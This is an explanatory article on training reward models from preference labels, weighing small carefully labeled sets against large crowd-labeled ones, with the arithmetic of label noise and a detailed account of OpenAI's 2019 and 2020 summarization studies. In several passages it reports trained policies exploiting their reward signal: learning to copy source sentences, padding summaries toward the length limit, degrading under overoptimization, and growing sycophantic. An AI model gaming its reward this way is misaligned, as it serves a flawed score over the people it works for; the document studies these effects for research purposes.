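# Small, carefully labeled preference sets and large crowd-labeled sets for training reward models

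## Preference labels, reward models and what label quality means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its outputs. People compare two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. Each recorded choice is a preference label. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these labels to give any answer a score that predicts what people would choose. Developers then train the language model, called the policy in this role, to produce answers that score highly. OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019 and 2020 for narrower tasks such as summarizing text. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each described using it to turn base models, which have only learned to continue text, into assistants that follow instructions.

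A developer with a fixed budget for preference labels has to decide what kind to buy. Crowd workers, whom a platform recruits in large numbers with light screening, are cheap. Supervised labelers, whom a research team or a vendor trains and corrects, cost more, and specialists with a relevant degree or work experience cost more still. The usual advice favors the small, careful set, but Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, called this "folk wisdom" and found no rigorous study behind it. The choice depends partly on how quickly errors reduce the value of a label, which can be calculated, and partly on what "careful" means, which varies a good deal from one dataset to the next.

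### From a comparison to a training signal

For example, a labeler might compare two answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Answer A explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red, while answer B attributes the color to reflection from the sea. The labeler picks A. At this stage of its training, the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.7.

To learn from the choice, the training procedure needs a probability. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the prevalent way to get one, the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

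P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The scores differ by 0.5, so the probability is 62%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.7 would also give 62%, because the probability depends only on the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences.

The loss on the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. If the labeler picked A, the loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.47. If the labeler picked B, it is −ln 0.38, or about 0.97. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. The strength of one label's effect on the gap equals the probability the model gave to the other outcome, so the label "A" widens the gap with a strength of 0.38, and the label "B" narrows it with a strength of 0.62. Once the model gives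 the right answer the higher probability, a wrong label therefore has a stronger effect on the gap than a right one. At a gap of 2, the probability for A is 88%, and another correct label changes little.

Labelers often record more than which answer they prefer, such as a rating from 1 to 5 or how much better one answer is. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces this to a chosen and a rejected answer before training.

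Developers then train the policy to maximize its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the exact solution. The new probability of an answer is its old probability times exp(β × score), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one, where β measures how strongly training favors higher scores. If the starting model produced A and B equally often and A scores 2 points higher, the trained policy gives A 88% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 2. Real training only approximates this. A simpler method, best-of-N, leaves the policy unchanged, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Both methods use the score instead of people to judge new answers, so the labelers' mistakes affect which answers are favored.

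### Five things "high quality" can mean

One common way to check label quality is to measure how often labelers agree with the researchers, who write the guidelines and label some of the same pairs themselves. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that agreement below 75% counted against candidate labelers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. OpenAI's earlier summarization work also measured quality largely this way.

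Labelers can also agree with each other. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people make the same choice; guessing gives 50% with two options and 25% with four. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two labelers each pick the first answer half the time, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. If they each pick it 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pairs by chance, and 73% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16.

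An agreement rate is easily misread as an accuracy. If two labelers each pick the right answer 73% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Conversely, the 73% agreement rate that Shen and colleagues quote for general instruction-following tasks would correspond to about 84% accuracy under the same assumption.

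Agreement between annotators does not guarantee that their labels are correct. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowd workers to mark errors in model outputs. The workers were paying attention, since they gave lower ratings more than 97% of the time when the researchers slipped in an answer to a different prompt. They also agreed reasonably well about which outputs contained factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. But in a second experiment, the workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found by carefully checking 300 examples for each type of error. The paper calls these careful labels "expert", in quotation marks, but the researchers made them themselves and were not selected for their knowledge of the subjects.

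Strictly speaking, a specialist is a labeler whom a project admits because of a degree, work experience or command of a language. The term describes the labeler rather than the quality of the labels. Such a background makes a correct label more likely on a question about drug interactions, but it is less clear that it helps in judging which of two birthday poems is nicer. Specialists can also make mistakes when they rush.

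These four all concern the labeler or the label, while the remaining one concerns which prompts and pairs of outputs people see in the first place. Selecting, filtering or correcting any of this before training is called curation. It can matter more than dataset size, and none of the gains described here requires a better labeler. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks a known better answer above a worse one. Training on 10,000 pairs from a safety dataset produced a higher score than training on 140,000 pairs from a general one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a seed set brought almost no gain, while adding curated pairs did improve results. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that a labeling budget brings more improvement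 when spent on pairs to which the current model gives similar scores, although a program supplied the labels and the study treated easy and hard pairs as costing the same to label.

Which kind of quality a project ought to check depends on what its labels are for, and Coyne has the most useful account of that. On what he calls the extension model, labelers carry the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. A label that departs from what the designers would have said is then simply wrong, they may overrule it, and checking labelers against the researchers' own answers is the right test. On the evidence model, labels are independent evidence about something, such as whether a stated dosage is correct. The designers then have a reason to believe a competent labeler who disagrees with them, and it makes sense to select for expertise. Evidence can also concern what a community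 thinks, for instance what it finds offensive, and in that case disagreement among labelers is part of the finding. (Coyne has a third model, authority, on which a representative group has standing to decide how the system should behave, whatever the designers think.)

Coyne places InstructGPT under the extension model. He also finds projects that mix the models without saying so. An instruction to choose the "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answer leaves a labeler to guess whose standard applies. An error rate is the share of labels that pick the worse output by the chosen standard, so it is undefined until someone chooses that standard. Once the standard is fixed, the arithmetic is the same for either model.

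### Noise against number

Let e be the error rate, and suppose that errors strike at random, with the same probability on every pair. If an error-free label would favor A with probability p, the recorded label favors A with probability

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

*ROPO* (2024), a paper on training with noisy preferences, derives the same relation. Labeling errors at rate e multiply each preference's distance from an even split by 1 − 2e. At an error rate of 27%, a 70% preference shows up in the data as 59%.

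The order of the two answers stays the same as long as e is below 50%, because q is then above one half whenever p is. Shen and colleagues saw this when they flipped labels at random. They describe accuracy as unaffected until 30 to 40% of labels were wrong, while the predicted probabilities clustered around 50%. "Unaffected" overstates the result. With 30% of labels flipped, their models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on dataset and model, so the worst case was a serious loss of 21%.

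A smaller preference is harder to tell from chance, so noise makes labeling more expensive. Fisher information measures how much one observation contributes to an estimate, in this case of the score gap. For a yes-or-no label, it is the square of how strongly the probability of a yes responds to the gap, divided by the label's variance. On a close pair, where p is near one half, the variance is about ¼ with or without errors, but errors shrink the response by a factor of 1 − 2e. A noisy label therefore carries (1 − 2e)² of the information in a clean one. By the same rule, an effect half as large takes four times as many observations to detect.

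Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) also derive this factor, by a different method, in *Provably Robust DPO*. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. They prove that when a fraction e of labels is flipped, their corrected version of DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many samples as clean data would require. This result is an upper bound and assumes the flip rate is known, but the correction can also be applied to reward models. In one test, they used a reward model to train a small language model to write favorable film reviews. The average reward was 0.99 with clean labels and 0.78 with 40% of labels flipped. The corrected loss raised the latter to 0.94.

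Now the prices. A budget buys labels in inverse proportion to their price, so what matters is information per dollar, (1 − 2e)² divided by the price. A careful label and a crowd label are equally good buys when

price of careful label / price of crowd label = ((1 − 2e of careful label) / (1 − 2e of crowd label))².

For careful labels with 85% accuracy and crowd labels with 73%, this is (0.70 / 0.46)², or about 2.3. Careful labels are the better purchase if each costs less than 2.3 times as much as a crowd label. Above that price, it is better to buy a larger set of crowd labels.

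| Accuracy of label | Information relative to a clean label | Break-even price, in 73% labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 73% | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1.7 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 4.7 |

Even a perfect label is worth fewer than five labels that are 73% accurate, which limits how much it makes sense to pay a physician for one. An 85% label is worth twelve labels at 60%, so the case for careful labeling depends mostly on how inaccurate the crowd labels are. The comparison should also use the price of the whole labeled pair, including the prompt and the outputs. If producing those costs as much as one crowd label, the break-even price of an 85% label, compared with 73% crowd labels, rises from 2.3 to 3.6 times the price of a crowd label. Whether specialists' actual prices stay under such limits is an empirical question.

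If two labelers have the same error rate e, make errors independently and pick each option equally often, their kappa is exactly (1 − 2e)². A team with no answer key can therefore estimate the information per label from its own agreement figures, provided its labelers' errors are independent.

The constant error rate is a simplification. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates labelers who make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, which is surely more realistic. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this by dividing every quality gap by a noise scale. If labelers get a pair right 90% of the time, doubling the scale lowers that to 75%. If 85% and 73% are two groups' accuracies on the same typical pair, the less accurate group has a noise scale 1.74 times as large. The break-even price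 is then about 3.0 on near-ties and 2.0 on the typical pair, so the estimate of 2.3 is best treated as a range from two to three.

Under either kind of random noise, more labels eventually make up for worse ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models on 300,000 simulated comparisons, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions. Performance followed the same trend as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts that trend only for larger numbers of comparisons.

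### Three votes on one pair, or one vote on three

Instead of hiring better labelers, a project can ask several ordinary ones about the same pair and take the majority, which *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes as standard practice. Three independent labelers at 73% produce a correct majority when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.73³ + 3 × 0.73² × 0.27 = 0.39 + 0.43 = 0.82

Taking the majority of three labels per pair raises the dataset's accuracy to 82%, but it yields about a third less information than collecting one label on each of three different pairs. The majority label carries (1 − 2 × 0.18)², or about 0.41, of the information in a clean label, while the three single labels together carry 3 × 0.21, or 0.63. Recording whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1 raises the 0.41 to 0.46, still well below 0.63.

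The calculation assumes that new pairs cost nothing to prepare. That is nearly true when a language model writes the answers, but not when a project needs, say, real questions from hospital staff. Voting becomes the better use of money once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.1 times as much as labeling it. It also makes sense for test sets, where wrong labels distort the measurement.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, studied the same choice for image recognition. They proved that one label per image is the best use of a fixed budget when workers are at least 82.5% accurate. Labelers at 73% fall below that threshold, but in the experiments single labels also worked better at much lower accuracies, both with simulated workers and with the real crowd labels of a large photo collection. However, their algorithm estimates each worker's reliability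 by comparing the worker's labels with the model's predictions. With a more conventional algorithm, and simulated workers of whom four in five answered at random, results improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, because the overlap showed which workers were guessing. A project that cannot otherwise identify its careless labelers therefore has a reason to buy some repeat labels.

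### Errors that labelers share

The reasoning so far depends on labeling errors being random. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item and has no consistent direction, from systematic error, which departs from the intended measure in a consistent and predictable way. Averaging reduces only random error. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that majority voting implicitly assumes that labelers are independent and equally reliable.

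People who work from the same guidelines, under the same time pressure and with the same gaps in their knowledge, tend to make the same mistakes. *Odds Law* (2026) shows how this reduces the benefit of adding judges. If the votes of n judges have correlation γ, their vote share varies as much as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent judges, a number that never exceeds 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand judges are equivalent to about ten independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models acting as judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the same items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The figure for human labelers could be quite different.

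Correlation between labelers' errors only slows the averaging down by itself. Pairs on which most labelers prefer the wrong answer are a bigger problem, because adding labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose answer A is confident and false, answer B is hesitant and true, and 60% of labelers prefer A. A majority of three labelers picks A 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it 98% of the time.

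Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that such pairs are common. They used hidden instructions to make models answer either assertively or cautiously. Judged against the researchers' own check, crowd workers missed more factual errors in the assertive outputs than in the cautious ones. Other causes remain speculative. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that sustained stressful or distressing working conditions could shift what many labelers reward in the same direction. They present a plan for testing this but no data.

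Policy training then makes a shared bias worse. With 60% of labels favoring the false answer, the reward model scores that answer 0.41 higher. A policy that initially produced the two answers equally often gives the false one 60% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 5. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. If agreeable answers score higher on average, even mild optimization produces more of them. Random errors, by contrast, shrink the reward gap without reversing it, and a larger β can make up for the shrinkage.

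The break-even price therefore covers only part of what a careful label might offer. If a specialist knows that the confident answer is false, no number of crowd labels that reflect the common misconception can replace the specialist's label. Supervision is less certain to help, because training labelers on the researchers' guidelines reduces their random errors but also passes on the researchers' own mistakes. This is not a defect in Coyne's extension model, where the researchers' judgment is the standard, but it is a bias when the labels are supposed to be evidence about something like a drug dosage. As that bias spreads, labelers will agree more with the researchers and with each other.

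## OpenAI's summarization work of 2019 and 2020

A shared labeling error of this kind spoiled OpenAI's first attempt to train a summarizer on preference labels. In 2019 the labelers favored summaries that copied sentences from the source, the model learned to copy, and the researchers concluded that poor data was holding them back. A year later, mostly the same team supervised its labelers much more closely and got better summaries without the copying. The two studies offer only a rough comparison of careful and less careful labels, because so much else changed between them that the effect of the better labels is hard to isolate. They also don't compare a small set with a large one, since the second set had slightly more labels than the first.

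### A model that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to summarize text. They used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts from the discussion site Reddit, whose users often add their own short summary under the heading "TL;DR". The main model for each dataset used 60,000 labels from freelancers working through Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. For each label, a freelancer read the text and picked the best of four summaries, which made better use of the reading time than offering fewer options. The reward model learned from these choices using a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula, where the probability of picking a summary is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all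 four.

The researchers collected labels while the policy was training. As a policy changes, its outputs become less like the ones the reward model was trained on, so the researchers kept sending new outputs to the labelers and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the usual wait for a label as about 30 minutes.

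Three of the labelers voted on each of 1,024 texts per dataset, and the majority preferred the trained model's summary to the human-written reference on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. It varied which sentences it copied. For example, it began its summary with the first three words of the post 28% of the time overall, but almost never when the post opened with "hi" or "hello". Still, copying the first three sentences of the text, which requires no learning, beat the trained model on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

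The researchers offer two explanations for why labelers preferred copied summaries. Their instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. They checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model. The copying model produced 26 accurate summaries for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 6 for each from the original GPT-2. A version trained to imitate human-written summaries produced 8 for Reddit and 19 for news. Labelers who followed the instructions exactly would often have picked the copied summary because the others contained false statements.

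That cannot explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to the human-written references, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI suspected that labelers wanted to work quickly and picked whichever summary copied, because copying is quick to check. The team inferred this from the results and did not observe it directly.

### What the agreement figures reveal

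To measure label quality, the researchers had five labelers answer 5% of the questions. Two of the researchers then labeled 100 of these questions themselves, for the Reddit task and for a simpler one in which the model continued a passage of fiction in a positive, happy tone.

| Who is compared | Positive continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
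| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues report 38% agreement between authors and labelers for positive continuations and 46% for Reddit, but the appendix lists these as the rates of agreement between two labelers. The appendix is probably right, because it gives a margin of only 2 points for the disputed figures and 5 points for every figure involving an author. Pairs of labelers were far more common than pairs that included an author, so the figures for labelers should have the smaller margin.

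If so, the two tasks had different problems. Suppose that each person either recognizes the best of the four options or picks at random. Two people then agree with probability

¼ + ¾ × (first person's recognition rate) × (second person's recognition rate).

On Reddit, the authors' 61% agreement with each other implies a recognition rate of 69%, and the labelers' 46% implies 53%. These rates predict that an author and a labeler would agree 52% of the time, but they agreed only 38% of the time, well below the prediction even with the 5-point margin. For positive continuations, the same calculation predicts 47%, close to the observed 44%. The labelers thus behaved like less reliable versions of the authors on continuations, but they seem to have shared a partly different standard for Reddit summaries.

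All 100 questions showed outputs of the original GPT-2, so the figures describe label quality at the start of training. Quality may have been worse later.

### More labels did not clearly help

Random noise does not seem to have been the main trouble, because the positive-continuation task needed very few labels even though its labelers agreed with each other less. Labelers preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 labels to the original model's 88% of the time. On a second style task, which asked for vivid physical description, the figure was 86% with the same number of labels. Models trained on 20,000 labels won only 52% and 53% of comparisons against the 5,000-label models, and performance fell only with fewer than 5,000. It also made no difference whether labels were collected during training or all beforehand, from the original model's outputs.

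The researchers point to earlier evidence that language models can learn to classify sentiment from a handful of examples. This would mean the labels mostly had to indicate which of the model's existing distinctions mattered. Shortcuts also do less harm on such a task, because the researchers more or less wanted a quick impression of whether a passage sounds happy.

The labels had to come from the right task. The researchers trained another policy on the scores of a program that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and labelers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human choices in 77% of cases. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the researchers used this program as an error-free labeler. They needed 20,000 to 60,000 of its choices to train a policy that nearly matched one trained directly on its scores. That is a stricter target than pleasing human judges, so the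 result is consistent with the 5,000 figure, but it means that a tiny set would be insufficient for some purposes even if every label were correct.

It is hard to tell how the number of labels affected summarization. The table shows the share of comparisons that the 60,000-label model won against models trained on fewer labels.

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
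| 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |

On Reddit, doubling the labels from 30,000 to 60,000 apparently made the summaries worse, while on news the model with a quarter of the labels came out slightly ahead. Ziegler and colleagues see clearer returns in ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words a summary shares with the human reference. Their average ROUGE score on Reddit rises with each doubling, from 10.1 to 11.0 to 11.2. On news, however, it goes from 29.6 to 27.0 to 28.7, which contradicts their claim of returns on both datasets. The erratic pattern is most likely due to chance. Training runs varied considerably, and repeating them with human labelers was too expensive.

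### Why the errors went unnoticed

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor and that collecting labels during training had lowered it. Scale AI's quality control began with a small group of trusted labelers, who learned the task from a short description and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labeled. The trusted labelers then labeled many examples, and Scale used those on which several of them agreed as test questions. It mixed these into the freelancers' work and removed people who did badly on them.

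The test questions used outputs of the original model, so labelers could recognize them once the policy changed and the real questions began to look different. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. The team often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished. A perhaps deeper weakness was that a test based on agreement among labelers cannot expose a shortcut that the trusted labelers also take. Scale sometimes checked against the researchers' own labels, but only a small number of them.

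A labeler might have to choose between a summary that leaves out the main point and one that gets a detail wrong, and honest people weigh those faults differently. The researchers agreed with each other only 61% of the time, so it was hard to tell a careless labeler from one with different priorities. They doubted that averaging more labels would solve all these difficulties, and suggested asking people to describe a summary's faults or propose a correction, because two people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are real.

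Collecting labels during training seemed to help somewhat. With 60,000 labels each, the model trained this way beat the one trained on labels collected beforehand in 64% of Reddit comparisons and 65% of news comparisons, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. OpenAI still planned to switch to collecting labels in large batches, which would leave time to check them before use.

### How the 2020 team supervised its labelers

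Six of the eight authors also worked on the follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), for which the team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each label now covered two summaries. Because a choice among four implies that the winner beat three others, the new set had slightly more labels but fewer pairwise comparisons than a set of 60,000 four-way choices.

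According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's announcement of this second study, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the number of summaries they judged. The contractors came from the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling companies, Lionbridge and Scale, which had also been the supplier in 2019. The biggest change from 2019 was how the researchers worked with the contractors.

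The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group. The 2019 instructions for Reddit had four short points. The new ones described six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style.

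Each new labeler went through paid training on a common set of summaries. For some comparisons, the labeler learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labelers had to meet minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers to stay on.

In the main work, labelers read the summaries before they saw the post and wrote down what they thought each one meant. The team called these notes "naive interpretations". They bring out ambiguities that a reader no longer notices after reading the post. They probably also made the old shortcut of looking for copied sentences harder to use, since labelers hadn't yet seen the original. The labelers then read the post and marked their preference on a nine-point scale, from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other.

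About 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The team used these to calculate agreement rates and showed labelers where they had disagreed with others. The researchers occasionally answered questions themselves to check how closely each labeler agreed with them. Labelers could raise difficult cases in a shared chat room, during office hours or occasionally in a one-on-one video call. The team kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest. This process took thousands of hours of labelers' time and considerable time from the researchers.

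Stiennon and colleagues did not select labelers for expertise in summarization. Of the 21 labelers who answered an optional survey, 57% had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, 14% had finished only high school, and one had a doctorate. About two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships, so it isn't obvious what a specialist would have added. The goal was to produce summaries that were as good as possible by the researchers' own judgment, and they said they hired labelers because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. This is a very clear example of Coyne's extension model.

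### Did the labelers learn the researchers' standard?

In the study's best-known figures, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Labelers therefore matched the researchers about as well as the researchers matched each other. Both figures cover only pairs of summaries from one model, the kind researchers had labeled most. Across the whole training set, the team estimated labeler-researcher agreement at 73%, and labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest.

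The 2019 and 2020 percentages are not directly comparable because the number of options changed. After a kappa-style correction for chance, agreement between researchers fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.46. Agreement between labelers and researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54 on the pairs behind the 77% figure, and to 0.46 across the whole training set. Some of that increase is an artifact, since the 2020 team left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent, but the researchers' agreement with each other did not rise despite the same omission.

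The calculation that revealed a separate standard among labelers in 2019 shows no sign of one here. On the pairs behind the 77% figure, labelers agreed with each other 69% of the time. If labelers and researchers either recognized the better summary or guessed, a labeler and a researcher should have agreed about 71% of the time. They actually agreed more often than that.

In 2019, labelers preferred a copy of the post's first three sentences to the human reference summary on 97% of Reddit posts. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues reported that such simple copying performed poorly with their labelers on Reddit. Better reference summaries may account for part of the change, because the team had also removed many poor ones from the data. When the 2020 labelers compared two summaries from the same model, they still chose the one that copied more 58% of the time, compared with 62% for the researchers.

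The 2020 labelers still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, rating them 6.2 out of 7 on average against 5.5. Most of that gap came from the copied text being longer. This time the researchers reviewed the labelers' judgments and mostly agreed with them. They examined 20 cases in which labelers had strongly favored the copied sentences. The reference omitted a key point of the article in 13 of these and contained information that was not in the article in 10. The references were highlights from the news sites, and their writers could often assume that readers had seen the headline. The 2019 labelers' preference for copied text over news references may therefore have been more reasonable than the researchers thought, and the Reddit results are stronger evidence of bad labeling.

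### Results, and what else had changed

The final policies were much better than the supervised models, which had learned only to imitate human-written summaries. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached about 70%, and labelers gave its summaries a perfect score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the references. This policy copied no more than its supervised starting model did. In its summaries, 46% of adjacent word pairs followed the original post, compared with 49% for the starting model.

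The gap between 61% and 43% shows the value of training on preference labels over imitating summaries written by Reddit users. The study trained no policy on careless preference labels, so it doesn't measure how much careful labeling helped. The comparison also favors preference labels because the Reddit summaries are often not good summaries of the posts, as *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) points out.

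That follow-up, by much of the same team and with many of the same labelers, ran a fairer test on passages from books. The labelers wrote summaries and also compared the model's summaries. A policy trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. A policy trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. Comparisons also took about a third as long to collect as written summaries. Preference labels thus kept their advantage when equally well-trained people wrote the examples, at least once the model had learned the basics.

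As for the improvement from 2019 to 2020, better labeling has a lot of competition as an explanation.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point of the main policies | GPT-2 without training on summaries | A model trained on human-written summaries |
| Label collection | Continuous, during policy training | Large batches between rounds of training |
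| Options per label | Four | Two |
| Human references among the options | None | In about 44% of pairs |
| Training texts | Reddit posts and news articles | Reddit posts only, filtered by topic and quality |
| Length limit | 75 tokens (words or parts of words) | 48 tokens |
| Policy and value network | Shared parameters | Separate parameters |

The value network in the last row predicts the eventual reward during policy training. Stiennon and colleagues tested the switch to separate networks on its own and found that it clearly increased reward. They also filtered about 3 million Reddit posts down to 123,169, removing duplicates, posts from forums that outsiders would struggle to follow, and posts whose reference summaries were shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48.

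Copying probably depended most on the starting model. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues also ran their experiment starting from a model trained on human-written summaries. Without changing the labeling system, they saw copying drop from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news. But they judged only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries from this model accurate, and the labelers preferred the copying model 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news. Starting from a supervised model can therefore explain why the 2020 policies wrote in their own words, but not why people liked their summaries.

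Larger models may explain some of the improvement from 2019 to 2020. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out labels by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters is 3.1 doublings, or about 5.6 points. To gain as much from data alone, the team would have needed about thirty times as many labels, assuming the trend continued that far. The policy also grew, which presumably improved its summaries.

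In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the improvement with model size on this task using openly available models. Their policies with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter policy, although GPT-3.5, rather than people, judged the comparison.

No experiment in either year varied how carefully people labeled while holding the model and training method fixed. OpenAI credited the progress to larger models and more feedback as well as closer work with labelers. Better labeling very likely helped, since labelers' agreement with the researchers rose so much, but the two studies don't isolate its share of the gain.

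### Discarding labels and repeating them

The 2020 team ran some comparisons within its own dataset, and the results do not favor strict selection. The reward model learned less from low-confidence labels than from high-confidence ones, but removing the low-confidence labels made it less accurate. Excluding workers who agreed less often with others did not help either.

Both results fit the arithmetic for random errors. A label with 65% accuracy still carries more than 40% as much information as one with 73%, so throwing it away is a loss. But the results are narrow in scope. The researchers had already dismissed their weakest labelers, which left few very bad labels to remove, and they tested only whether to keep or discard labels they had already paid for. Deciding which labels to buy is different, because the money saved on weak labels could go toward better ones. Stiennon and colleagues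 describe these results in a few sentences and give no figures. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that filtering did help in the far rougher collections of later years.

The team also tried taking the most common answer of three labelers, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on pairs with enough repeated labels. This looks like a small gain for three times the labeling, but it understates the benefit because the researchers were themselves inconsistent. They agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies that each was about 84% accurate if their errors were independent. Even a perfect labeler would then match a researcher on only about 84% of pairs.

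The figures are still good enough to compare collecting three votes per pair with labeling new pairs. A three-vote label carries about 1.5 times as much information as a single label, measured by squared distance from chance, while spending the same effort on new pairs would triple the data. Based on the study's scaling trend, 1.5 times the information should add about 0.6 points to the reward model's accuracy, and three times the data should add about 1.7 points. The team usually collected one label per pair so that it could label as many pairs as possible, which was the right decision by these estimates.

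### The preference for longer summaries

Although the 2020 labelers were closely supervised, they still tended to favor longer summaries, and the policies learned to write almost up to the length limit. After a statistical correction for length, the share of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries that people preferred to the references fell from about 70% to 65%. Length accounted for roughly a third of the policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

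The reward model favored longer summaries more strongly than people did. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, but the largest reward model used for policy training preferred it less than two-thirds of the time. Training a policy too hard against an earlier reward model eventually made its summaries worse in people's judgment, even as the predicted reward kept rising.

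Given two summaries from the same model, the researchers chose the longer one 56% of the time and the labelers 54%. Careless labeling therefore doesn't explain the length effect. The labelers made little error by the researchers' own standard, and training them to agree more closely with the researchers would have preserved the preference for longer summaries.

A year later, Wu and colleagues addressed the effect of length on judged quality by asking labelers to treat each summary's length as a budget and decide which summary made better use of its budget. With this instruction and many of the same labelers, length no longer had a significant effect.

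## Anthropic's large crowd-labeled set and the effect of wrong labels

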